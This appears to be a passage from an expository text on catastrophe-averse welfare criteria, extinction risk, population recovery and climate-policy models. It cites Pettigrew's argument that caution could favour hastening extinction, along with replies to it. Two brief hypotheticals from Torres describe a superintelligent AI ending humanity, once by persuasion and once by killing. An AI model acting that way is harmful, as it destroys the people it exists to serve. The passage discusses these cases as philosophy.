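The planner who squares the number of deaths ranks option A above option C, but it is hard to justify using squares rather than cubes or some other rule. In 2008 the economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber derived a family of catastrophe-averse criteria from more general principles. They considered successive generations in a world that could end, and looked for a rule that treats every generation equally.

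### A rule that ignores how the dead fared

Fleurbaey and Zuber compare this derivation with their own in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*. Bommier and Zuber made four main assumptions:

1. Society ranks risky options by the expected value of some measure of social welfare.
2. If people's risks are independent, society follows their unanimous preferences.
3. No generation counts for more because of when it lives.
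4. The ranking of options does not depend on how well off the dead were.

The fourth assumption, which economists call *independence from the utilities of the dead*, rules out squaring because squaring makes decisions about living people depend on how long dead people lived. Suppose ten people in an earlier generation all died young, ten people are alive now, and the planner squares the running total of early deaths. One more certain death would raise the total from 10 to 11, and extinction would raise it to 20. The planner would then consider one certain death as bad as an extinction risk of (121 − 100) / (400 − 100), or 7%. If the earlier ten had lived full lives, the figure would be 1%.

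Only two kinds of criterion satisfy all four assumptions. One adds up everyone's well-being, as the utilitarian criterion does. The other multiplies:

V = [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂) … (1 − εuₙ)] / ε

Here u₁ is the first person's well-being and ε is a number the planner chooses, small enough to keep every bracket positive. The planner is catastrophe averse if ε is positive and favours Keeney's risk equity if ε is negative. As ε goes to zero, the formula approaches the plain sum. Fleurbaey and Zuber write the same product with the opposite sign for ε.

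The dead can be left out of the comparison because their brackets multiply every possible outcome by the same number. The product also explains the second assumption. If people's risks are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so only each person's own expected well-being matters. If the risks are correlated, this shortcut fails, and the planner has to consider who dies with whom.

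### The ten people again

Suppose ε is about 0.181. Each survivor then multiplies the product by 0.819, or exp(−0.2), and each death leaves it unchanged. Apart from a constant, an outcome's score is therefore 1 − exp(−0.2 × survivors). The 0.2 is an arbitrary example, and neither it nor the scores below come from Bommier and Zuber.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 9 | 9 | 9 |
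| Catastrophe-averse score | 0.835 | 0.832 | 0.778 |

Option A is certain to leave nine survivors, so it scores 1 − exp(−1.8), or 0.835. Option C has a 90% chance of leaving ten, so it scores 0.9 × [1 − exp(−2)], or 0.778. Option C would be as bad as option A if the chance that everyone dies fell to 3.5%. The equivalent extinction risk for one certain death is therefore 3.5%, compared with 10% under the utilitarian criterion and 19% under Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root.

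The planner is cautious because each additional survivor adds less to the score than the one before. Going from no survivors to one adds 0.181, while going from nine to ten adds 0.030. Option D, in which everyone knows that Ann will die, scores the same as option A, because the score does not depend on who faced the risk beforehand.

Ignoring the past also affects people who are still alive. If each of the ten has already had 60% of the well-being of a full life, the planner's choice can affect only the remaining 40%. If the planner applies the same 0.2 to total well-being, it is less cautious because less is at stake, and the extinction risk it treats as equivalent to one certain death rises to 6.8%.

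### Can this planner also dislike inequality?

People who face no risk can change what Fleurbaey's criterion recommends. Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate this with Robinson and Friday, who live on opposite sides of an island. Robinson wants to climb a tree and might fall. Neither the climb nor a fall would affect Friday. A planner who considers only the worst-off person allows the climb if Robinson is worse off than Friday whether or not he falls. If Robinson would be better off than Friday without a fall and worse off after one, the same planner may forbid it.

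*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* therefore adds a requirement to Fleurbaey's conditions: people who face no risk and have the same well-being under both options should not affect the ranking. Again, only the sum and a product meet all the conditions. The paper then requires that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one count as an improvement, provided their positions don't reverse. This rules out the sum and every catastrophe-averse version of the product.

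Suppose society consists of Ann and Bob, and ε is 0.181. If each has a well-being of 0.5, the formula gives them a combined score of 0.173 (before dividing by ε). If Ann has 1 and Bob has 0, the score is 0.181, so the catastrophe-averse planner prefers that one person has everything. The planner could avoid this by adding up everyone's well-being first and then applying the exponential formula to the total, which ranks the two distributions equally. But that planner would be cautious about a gamble that affects only Ann, even if Ann is happy to take it.

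The product leaves limited room for planners who dislike inequality. If well-being can take any positive value, the most inequality-averse planner who meets the conditions multiplies everyone's well-being together. A more inequality-averse planner must assume that people's levels of well-being lie close together. To be more averse to inequality than a common benchmark, which adds up −1/u for each person with well-being u, the planner must assume that everyone is less than twice as well off as anyone else. That excludes cases in which some people live and others die with a well-being of 0.

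The number of people who are not in danger can also matter, even when their well-being does not. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's main version, the planner takes the nth root of the product, where n is the size of the whole population. For one such planner, a 13.4% risk of extinction is as bad as a death among the ten. If ten more people exist who are in no danger, an 11.6% risk that everyone in the first group dies is as bad as that death. Without the root, the extra people make no difference, but the planner no longer follows everyone's preferences when the whole population shares the same fate. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that a planner of this kind can respect unanimous preferences about shared risks for groups of only one size, such as single individuals who endanger only themselves or the whole population, but not both.

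### Why later generations count for less

Bommier and Zuber applied their criterion to a world that might end and found that a catastrophe-averse planner gives later generations less weight, even though the planner starts from the principle that all generations are equal.

Suppose one person lives in each generation, each with a well-being of 1, and after each generation there is a 1% chance that the world ends. The person in the tenth generation exists only if nine others have already lived. A catastrophe-averse planner values extra well-being less when the total is already large. The first generation also exists in outcomes where the world ends early and the total is small, so the planner values an improvement in its life more than the same improvement in the tenth generation.

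For a small gain to the person in generation t, the planner's weight is proportional to

[(1 − p) × exp(−0.2)]ᵗ

where p is the chance that the world ends after each generation. With p at 1%, each generation counts about 19% less than the one before. A utilitarian planner would reduce the weight by only 1%, the chance that the later person never exists. If p falls to 0.001%, the catastrophe-averse planner still gives each generation about 18% less weight than the last. Almost all of the discount comes from catastrophe aversion, so it remains however small the risk of extinction becomes.

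A planner who favours risk equity behaves in the opposite way and gives later generations more weight than their chance of existing would justify.

If the world were certain to last for a known number of generations, a catastrophe-averse planner who applies the exponential formula to total well-being would not discount, because every outcome would contain the same people and only their total well-being would matter. So raising the risk from zero to one in a billion changes the planner's priorities far more than raising it from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

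That jump happens because unlikely short futures dominate the calculation. In the example with p at 0.001%, the world has about a one in 10,000 chance of ending within ten generations, but those outcomes supply 86% of the weight the planner gives to the first generation's gains. In longer futures, the total is so large that one more unit hardly counts. Someone who thinks a planner should mostly care about what will probably happen has reason to doubt the result.

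### Avoiding a collapse

In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013) applied catastrophe aversion to a model of economic growth and climate change. Production emits greenhouse gases, which accumulate and raise the yearly chance of a collapse, after which people's earlier actions make no difference. A planner decides how much to consume, invest and spend on cleaner production.

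They compared two planners. A standard planner adds up well-being over time but gives it 1.5% less weight for each year of delay, simply because it comes later. A catastrophe-averse planner has no such impatience, but dislikes risk to the total well-being of all generations. For the second planner, the discount rate when consumption and risk are constant is

yearly risk of collapse + ε × yearly well-being

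Bommier and colleagues set the unavoidable yearly risk at 0.001%, which leaves a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years. They chose ε to give both planners the same long-run discount rate of about 1.5%. As long as nobody can affect the risk, the planners behave almost identically.

Once emissions affect the risk, the planners would give up very different amounts to reduce it. If θ is the standard planner's impatience and μ is the yearly risk of collapse, the catastrophe-averse planner values a small cut in the risk 1 + θ/μ times as much as the standard planner does. With θ at 1.5%, that is 2.5 times when the yearly risk is 1%, 16 times when it is 0.1%, and about 1,500 times when it is 0.001%.

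The multiple grows as the risk shrinks because a dollar spent on consumption today becomes worth less to the catastrophe-averse planner. If the world will probably last a very long time, total well-being will probably be enormous, and a little more consumption now would matter only if the world ended soon. Preventing the collapse therefore becomes more valuable relative to the dollar, even though the planner's discount rate stays the same.

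Bommier and colleagues then simulated two versions of the danger, with the risks from emissions 100 times higher in one than in the other. In the low-risk version, tripling the stock of carbon from its pre-industrial level would lower the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by 2.5 percentage points. The standard planner barely responds, but the catastrophe-averse planner switches to cleaner production after 15 periods and keeps the stock of carbon from ever doubling. In the high-risk version, the catastrophe-averse planner immediately diverts around 40% of output to cutting emissions.

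When the risk is high, the standard planner chooses much as the catastrophe-averse planner does when the risk is 100 times lower. Making the collapse worse also makes the standard planner more cautious. In the main simulations, consumption falls by about 85%, to a subsistence level. If it instead falls almost to nothing, which Bommier and colleagues associate with human extinction, the standard planner is about as cautious as the catastrophe-averse planner is when consumption falls by 85%.

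But the comparison depends on how impatient the standard planner is. When Bommier and colleagues reduce the impatience from 1.5% to 0.1% and adjust ε to match, the two planners choose nearly the same policies, mostly because the standard planner's policy changes. Their method ties catastrophe aversion to impatience, so a patient standard planner is compared with one that is nearly neutral toward catastrophe. The strict climate policy therefore doesn't require catastrophe aversion, since a utilitarian who gives future people nearly equal weight would also choose it.

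More catastrophe aversion doesn't always mean more effort to prevent a collapse. A higher ε, meaning more catastrophe aversion, makes the planner more afraid of an early end, but it also raises the discount rate, which makes present consumption more valuable compared with later well-being. Bommier and colleagues find that willingness to pay for safety could therefore rise or fall.

### Overriding what everyone wants

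A catastrophe-averse planner will sometimes reject the option that everyone affected prefers. In the ten-person example, a lottery that is certain to kill two people scores 0.798 and option C scores 0.778, so the planner would choose the lottery. But the lottery doubles each person's risk of death from 10% to 20%, so all ten would prefer option C.

A treatment with an 80% chance of curing each patient and a 20% chance of killing them shows where the planner and the people disagree. With ε at 0.181, leaving all ten ill (a well-being of 0.7 each) scores 0.743. The planner accepts the treatment if it works independently for each person, which scores 0.791, but refuses it if all ten live or die together, which scores 0.692. Fleurbaey's planner refuses it in the first case and accepts it in the second.

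Bommier and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner may not choose what is best for individuals in expectation, to reduce the risk to the group, and they do not claim that the planner is right to do so. Supporters could reply that the group's survival has value in itself, but a planner could value survival directly, as the ten people did when they cared whether anybody lived. A dislike of spread in the number of deaths also counts against a risk that might kill six of the ten but could never kill them all.

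### Choosing the parameter

Someone who accepts catastrophe aversion still has to decide how strong it should be. The table shows the extinction risk equivalent to one certain death among ten when we replace the 0.2 in the formula with other numbers.

| Number in the formula | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (favours risk equity) | 21.0% |
| 0 (utilitarian) | 10% |
| 0.05 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% |
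| 0.2 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.44% |
| 1 | 0.008% |

The four assumptions give no reason to choose one row over another. A planner could work backwards from the extinction risk that seems as bad as one certain death, but the criterion was supposed to answer that question. Bommier and colleagues instead infer ε from market interest rates. This makes the criterion consistent with how people save and invest, but people may discount future money for reasons unrelated to catastrophes, such as impatience.

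Population size makes the choice harder. If the planner keeps the 0.2 per survivor but considers a group of 20 in which two people are certain to die, the equivalent extinction risk falls from 3.5% to 0.92%. For ten certain deaths in a group of 100, it is one in 76 million, so the planner would accept those ten deaths to avoid any larger chance of losing everyone.

One could prevent this by setting the number to 2 divided by the population. The certain death of a tenth of the people is then equivalent to a 3.5% extinction risk in a group of any size. But the planner must decide which population to count. If the ten people are a village in a country of 1,000 and the planner counts everyone in the country, the number is 0.002, and the equivalent risk of losing the whole village is 9.9%, almost the same as for a utilitarian. If the planner counts only the village, the equivalent risk is 3.5%.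 The planner also gives up independence from people who are in no danger, which was the reason for choosing this family of criteria.

### Could caution favour an earlier end?

So far the worst possible outcome has been that everyone dies, with a well-being of 0. If some futures could be worse than that, a planner who dislikes risk might prefer extinction to risking them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that this preference follows from combining moderate caution with longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure and improve the long-run future. He does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject longtermists' views about value or their consequentialism, and says he is agnostic.

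Pettigrew relies on the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*. In this theory, a planner starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious planner first shrinks that chance, for instance by raising it to the power of 1.5. With that power, the planner would prefer a guaranteed 36 units of a good to a 50% chance of 100.

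This planner is also catastrophe averse. Option A scores 9, option B scores 8.71 and option C scores 10 × 0.9^1.5, or 8.54. The planner considers one certain death as bad as a 6.8% risk of extinction.

Pettigrew then considers four futures. The values are in years of life at the highest level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | almost 99% |
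| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Under ordinary expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly good, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But the cautious planner raises the chance of the happy future to the power of 1.5, which gives it a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion. Because the miserable future has more weight, the planner would rather give money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity than to one that works to prevent extinction.

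The result holds whatever the probability of near-term extinction. It is less secure if the happy future is worth more than the miserable one is bad, perhaps because it contains art and science as well as pleasure. With a power of 1.5, the result reverses once the happy future's value is about 2.5 times larger, and with a power of 1.6, once it is more than eight times larger. With a power of 1.5, it also reverses quickly if both charities spend part of the money on making the better futures more likely.

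The exponential formula gives a similar result if we allow negative well-being, which Bommier and Zuber did not. Suppose the ten people's lives will all be either wonderful, worth 1 each, or terrible, worth −1 each. A utilitarian would prefer this gamble to a quick end, worth 0, if the chance of wonderful lives is more than 50%. Under the exponential formula with the 0.2, the chance has to exceed 88%, or 98% if there are 20 people.

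Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion might apply to people who are not cautious. He imagines a climber who is leading a party of eight up a dangerous mountain and can't ask the others whether to go on. Five would want to continue and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when we choose for others and could harm them, we should give extra weight to the more cautious. Since most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too, everyone might have to choose as a cautious person would.

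Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains the climbers' case: the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is. Neither explanation requires anyone to adopt someone else's attitude to risk.

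They add that our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. In one of their examples, a couple choose between a quiet suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a city centre, where a different child would grow up bold. Each child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, with slightly better prospects in the suburb. If we judge each prospect by the attitude to risk of the child who would face it, we can end up favouring the city because the bold child minds the gamble less. It is odd for the parents to choose slightly worse prospects for that reason.

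These replies don't affect the argument for a planner who is cautious on their own account. That planner still overrules unanimous preferences, and Pettigrew answers this objection with a case in which either Ann or Bob takes a bet on a coin toss. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is cautious, and both prefer that Ann take the bet. But total well-being is one unit higher if Bob takes it, however the coin lands. So anyone, whatever their attitude to risk, must overrule Ann and Bob if they care about the total and never pick an option that is sure to turn out worse.

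That shows unanimity isn't always decisive, but Pettigrew's case depends on a difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes. In the ten-person example, everyone can have the same attitude and still prefer a 9.9% chance that all ten die to option A, yet the cautious planner refuses that gamble. Neither option is sure to turn out better, so Pettigrew's defence doesn't cover the refusal.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's strongest objection is practical. A planner who fears a miserable future can try to prevent it directly, for instance by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. However cautious the planner is, shifting probability from a miserable future to a happy or mediocre one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire. People want children, so humanity is unlikely to end by choice, and other ways of ending it, such as war or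 deliberate damage to the climate, might leave survivors in a miserable future.

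## Does the loss of the future make extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

A planner doesn't have to be cautious to think extinction far worse than any other disaster. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

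Parfit's reason was the length of the future. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes his point that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could carry that history on, but a war that killed everyone would end it.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion people would still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and hundred-year lives. A war that killed 99% of today's eight billion people would cause 7.92 billion deaths. Killing the other 80 million too would prevent those 500 trillion births, about 63,000 times the number of deaths in the war.

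Parfit supposes that each outcome is certain, so the planner's attitude to risk plays no part in this comparison. His conclusion doesn't follow from a dislike of large death tolls either. If a planner judges a war by the square of the number of deaths, the 99% war is already 98% as bad as the war that kills everyone, so the gap between the wars is small. A utilitarian planner who doesn't mind how deaths are spread, but who counts future people, agrees with Parfit.

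The same reasoning separates options A and C. Suppose the ten people would have 990 descendants, each with a well-being of 1, who will exist as long as anyone in the group survives. Option A loses one life. Option C has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives, or 100 on average. Expected deaths are still 1 in both, but the utilitarian planner now considers option C 100 times as bad. The extinction risk that is as bad as one certain death falls from 10% to 0.1%. With Sagan's figure, the certain death of 800 million people would be as bad as an extinction risk of about one in 625,000.

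### Would the population recover?

These figures assume that nine survivors have as many descendants as ten people would have had. Alexandrie and Eden call this assumption Recovery, and the comparison between options A and C depends heavily on it.

| If one of the ten dies, the number of descendants | Lives lost in option A | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 990 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Falls by 5% | 50.5 | 5.1% |
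| Falls by 10% | 100 | 10% |
| Falls by 20% | 199 | 19.9% |

If the death of a tenth of the group makes every later generation a tenth smaller, options A and C are tied again, as they were when the planner counted only the ten. Parfit's ranking would also reverse if the 99% war left the population at 1% of its normal size forever, because the gap between peace and that war would again be 99 times the gap between the two wars.

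Alexandrie and Eden examine what three standard models of population imply if a disaster kills people but leaves everything else intact. In a model where custom determines family size, survivors have no reason to have more children than before, so the population never catches up. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to explain modern birth rates, family size depends mainly on wealth and wages. If half the population died, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with. Greater wealth would make children easier to afford, but higher wages would increase the pay parents lose when they take time off work to raise them. When Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into this model, they find that the population can permanently shrink by a larger percentage than the disaster killed.

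Only the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, clearly implies recovery. Each survivor has more resources, so the population grows back to its limit. But this recovery depends on the natural resources surviving the disaster. In a summary of the research, Alexandrie explains that none of the three models implies recovery if people, machinery and natural resources all shrink in the same proportion, because each survivor is then as rich as before.

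This matters to a donor choosing which danger to spend money on. Suppose governments care only about people alive now, and have already divided their safety budgets so that, by that standard, an extra dollar does equal good against every danger. A donor who cares equally about all generations should then compare dangers by what Alexandrie and Eden call the *long-term value ratio*. This is the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a disaster, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. For extinction the ratio is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. For a disaster that kills one person in ten, the four rows of the table give ratios of about 0.01, 0.5, 1 and 2. Preventing extinction is the best use of the donor's money only if populations would recover at least partly from every other disaster.

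Even then, saving lives may not be the best way to enlarge the future. In the Malthusian model, a permanent increase in natural resources permanently raises the number of people they can support.

The argument makes smaller disasters worse without making extinction any less bad. How much worse depends on today's patterns of childbearing lasting for a very long time, so Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates. A temporary setback would hardly matter over millions of years. If the population took 10,000 years to recover from the 99% war and humanity then lasted to the end of Sagan's ten million years, the war would reduce the number of future lives by at most 0.1%. Parfit therefore needs to assume only that the population would eventually recover.

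### Do people who never live count?

The larger disagreement is about whether preventing someone's existence is a loss at all. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process. On *further-loss views*, it is also bad that humanity no longer exists. (A few philosophers think that non-existence would be an improvement, though most of them would still object to killing anyone.)

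In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligent AI persuades everybody, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years without anyone being killed or forced to do anything. People with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this, but the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes.

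Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks that a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. People who know that nobody will come after them could feel a despair that other disasters don't cause, since survivors usually comfort one another with the thought that life goes on. This would make a slow extinction worse than the deaths alone would make it. But this despair is no reason to rank option C below option A, because in option C the ten die together and nobody is left to feel it.

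Supporters of further-loss views can also disagree about what counts as extinction. Some count any intelligent descendants of ours, including artificial ones, as part of humanity. If a superintelligence killed everyone and its own life had at least as much moral value as ours, they could say that humanity, in this sense, had survived a mass killing. The absence of the 500 trillion future lives would then be a further loss only if nothing of similar value took their place.

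Even people who think that new lives matter may not judge a world by its total well-being. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, compare two ways of improving a world of ten billion people who each have a well-being of 1: raising everyone to 2, or adding new people with a well-being of 1.5. Maximising total well-being favours adding people if there are enough of them, but maximising average well-being always favours helping the existing people, because adding people at 1.5 can never raise the average to 2.

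Tarsney and Thomas show that the two planners agree more often if they remember everyone whom the choice doesn't affect, such as past people and animals. Suppose there are Z of these others, with an average well-being of z. Adding n people with a well-being of w changes the overall average by

n(w − z) / (Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, adding new people hardly changes the denominator, so doubling their number nearly doubles the benefit. A planner who cares about the average then behaves almost like one who adds up the amount by which each new life exceeds z. Preventing extinction can matter a great deal to this planner if future lives are better than the average life so far. If they are worse, the planner would prefer that they never begin.

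### Culture and shared projects

Counting lives leaves out things that many people would mourn. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, sees "a conservative dimension of valuing", meaning that to value something is partly to want it to last. Much of what we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, is human activity that would disappear with us. Others mention unfinished work, like a complete scientific account of the universe, or that no one would be left to remember the dead.

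In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has value in itself and that the right response to this value is to keep humanity going, rather than to maximise the number of happy lives. This distinction affects the calculation. Suppose the planner thinks that humanity's continued existence is worth as much as 90 lives, however many people there are, and sets aside the well-being of descendants. The loss from option A is still 1, while option C has a 10% chance of a loss of 100, so the equivalent extinction risk is 1%.

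This planner doesn't need to know whether the population will recover, which makes Alexandrie and Eden's challenge less important. The ranking also doesn't depend on whether the ten people care about somebody surviving. But the argument gives the planner no reason to use 90 lives instead of 9 or 9 million.

The losses Scheffler describes would probably begin before the last death. A war that killed 99% of people would also end many languages, orchestras and research projects, and those that could not be revived would be lost even though humanity survived. So his argument supports a loss that grows as more people die, while Frick's supports a sudden extra loss when the last person dies.

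### Does a greater danger weaken the case for preventing it?

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people spend less on preventing extinction as the danger grows, despite how much it would destroy. In their model, humanity has a fixed probability M of going extinct in each period, and each person has a probability m of dying in that period even if humanity survives. People give less weight to the future only because they, or those they care about, may not be alive to see it.

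Someone who cares only about their own life gives well-being t periods from now a weight of

[(1 − m)(1 − M)]ᵗ

Both risks reduce this weight in exactly the same way.

Now suppose the person cares equally about all members of their family line, and that births add a proportion b to the family in each period. The weight becomes

[(1 − m)(1 + b)(1 − M)]ᵗ

If births exactly replace deaths, the first two brackets multiply to 1 and only (1 − M)ᵗ remains. In effect, births insure the family against individual deaths but not against extinction. Growiec and Prettner get the same long-run result for a planner who adds up the well-being of all humanity.

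They also consider a gene's point of view. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so replacing every death with one birth makes up for only part of the loss. The table shows the weight each perspective gives to well-being 100 years ahead, assuming a constant population and, for the gene's perspective, a parameter chosen so that births make up for half of the effect of deaths.

| Whose perspective | Individual risk 1% a year, extinction risk 0.1% | Individual risk 0.1% a year, extinction risk 1% |
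|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 33% | 33% |
| Family line or planner | 90% | 37% |
| Genes | 55% | 35% |

Unlike the discounting that comes from catastrophe aversion, the planner's discount here is simply the chance that nobody will be alive.

Growiec and Prettner then argue that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient and invest less in the distant future, including in efforts to prevent extinction, so the danger will grow. This could help explain why governments spend little on preventing pandemics or on the risks of advanced AI.

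This last step doesn't follow from the equations, which contain no spending on prevention. A higher risk makes later benefits less likely to arrive but also leaves more danger to remove. We can see both effects in humanity's expected lifespan, which is 1/M years if the annual risk is M.

| Extinction risk each year | Expected length of the future | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from cutting the risk to 0.1% |
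|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 11 years | 900 years |
| 2% | 50 years | 2.6 years | 950 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.1 years | 990 years |

Growiec and Prettner are right if prevention can only slightly reduce a permanent danger. A small permanent cut is worth less when the risk is high, because someone who escapes extinction this year will probably meet it soon afterwards. But if prevention can nearly eliminate the danger, it is worth more when the risk is high. If the danger lasts only one year, after which the annual risk falls to 0.1%, cutting this year's risk by one percentage point adds about ten years to humanity's expected future, whether the risk was 2% or 10%.

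Delay also matters. If a safety programme takes 50 years to work, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving to benefit from it when the yearly extinction risk is 1%, and a 36% chance when it is 2%. The paradox is real in this case, because a higher risk makes the programme less likely to help.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities. They call it the only exception, but it covers most of what people mean by preventing extinction. They also observe that governments now act as though the risk were about zero. Someone who believes that has no reason to pay for prevention, so admitting the danger can hardly weaken their motive to do so. It can, however, weaken their interest in other long-term projects, such as building railways or saving for grandchildren.

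### What happens in models of climate policy

In a series of studies by Aurélie Méjean, Antonin Pottier, Stéphane Zuber and Fleurbaey, policy can change the extinction risk. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) uses an economic model in which cutting emissions reduces consumption at first, while warming raises the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. As in the work of Growiec and Prettner, the planner's only reason to favour earlier generations is the risk of extinction. The unavoidable risk is 0.1% a year, which alone would give humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

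The planner's attitude to population size depends on a number β. The planner maximises average well-being over everyone who ever lives if β is 0, and total well-being if β is 1. Another number, η, measures the planner's aversion to inequality between generations. Because the model assumes technology will make later generations richer, a high η normally makes the planner reluctant to have today's poorer people pay for climate policy.

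β makes no difference to the preferred policy if warming does not affect the extinction risk, but it matters a great deal if each degree of warming above 1°C adds even one in a million to the yearly risk. The table shows which of three policies the planner prefers in that second case: no new action, limiting warming to 3°C, or limiting it to 2°C.

| Inequality aversion (η) | Average well-being (β = 0) | Slight preference for larger populations (β = 0.1) | Total well-being (β = 1) |
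|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 3°C | 3°C | 2°C |
| 3 to 5 | No new action | 2°C | 2°C |

In the bottom row, a small concern for the number of people who will ever live changes the planner's choice from doing nothing to the strictest policy. This planner is very averse to inequality, which would usually be a reason to wait.

This result depends on how the planner compares extra consumption with extra lives. Inequality aversion makes additional consumption less valuable to anyone who is already comfortable, including the people who must pay. Suppose life is worth living above a consumption of 1 unit and a person consumes 10. That person's existence is worth about 230 times as much as 1% of their consumption if η is 1, about 900 times if η is 2, and about 4,950 times if η is 3. A very inequality-averse planner therefore gives up consumption readily to let more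 people live. At low values of η the planner also prefers strict limits, partly because the damage that warming does to richer future generations still matters a lot. Planners with intermediate values of η have the weakest reasons to act.

*When opposites attract*, a later version of the study by Méjean and colleagues, compares 250 limits on total carbon emissions. With η at 2.5 and β at 0.5, the best limit is 4,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if warming doesn't affect the risk of extinction. If each degree adds one in ten million to the yearly risk, the best limit falls to 2,800 billion tonnes. With the same added risk and η at 3, judging outcomes by total rather than average well-being lowers the best limit from 5,000 billion tonnes to less than 1,600 billion, close to the 2°C target.

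A danger of one in ten million can matter a great deal. With an unavoidable extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and two extra degrees of warming would shorten that by roughly ten weeks. Ten weeks of everyone's lives is a large loss to a planner who counts future people equally. The result depends on that equal treatment and on the assumed 0.1%, which Méjean and colleagues take from the British government's Stern Review of climate economics. They acknowledge that no data exist to estimate either risk, and that many people consider extinction through climate change highly unlikely.

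In *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) replace extinction with a sharp fall in population and consumption. They still find that strict policy is best when inequality aversion is either low or high, and that the preference for large populations hardly matters at those extremes. So the case for acting early doesn't depend entirely on losing the whole future.

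The 250 carbon limits also test the paradox of doom, since the planner discounts for extinction and can reduce its risk. As the added risk rises from one in ten million per degree to one in a hundred, the planner's policy generally becomes stricter. At one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the strictest limit, 400 billion tonnes, is best for every combination of β and η that Méjean and colleagues tried. The planner relaxes the limit only at one in ten, letting people consume while they can, which Méjean and colleagues call a "doom effect". At that level, a steady 2°C of warming would leave humanity about a one in 40,000 chance of surviving a century.

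## Do people and safety regulators count a large accident as worse per death?

In the climate models, economists decide how bad a catastrophe is, but researchers can also ask the public. Rheinberger and Treich quote a 1975 statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that people seem to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Some regulators therefore set especially strict limits on large accidents. But most surveys have found that people accept more harm from rare, severe accidents than from many small ones.

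### Surveys about accidents

One of the first surveys tested Keeney's two attitudes against each other. For *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott gave 118 people a choice like the one between options A and B, but with 100 people at risk instead of ten. Either one unidentified person would certainly die, or each of the 100 would face a separate 1% risk of death. Of the 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death, which avoids a 26% chance of two or more deaths. The decision analysts Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later asked 53 people the same question, and 42 preferred the separate risks.

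Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders vulnerable to a fatal disease. A health officer could give everyone a small dose of serum, leaving each with a 10% risk of dying, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Expected deaths were ten either way, and 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

Equal doses make the death toll more variable, so Rheinberger and Treich count choosing them as catastrophe acceptance. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. Respondents probably chose equal doses because they seemed fair. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

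Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people judged risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. The table gives some of the questions.

| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred students (1984) | Reduce accidents that kill one person, or accidents that kill 300? | Over 70% chose the single deaths |
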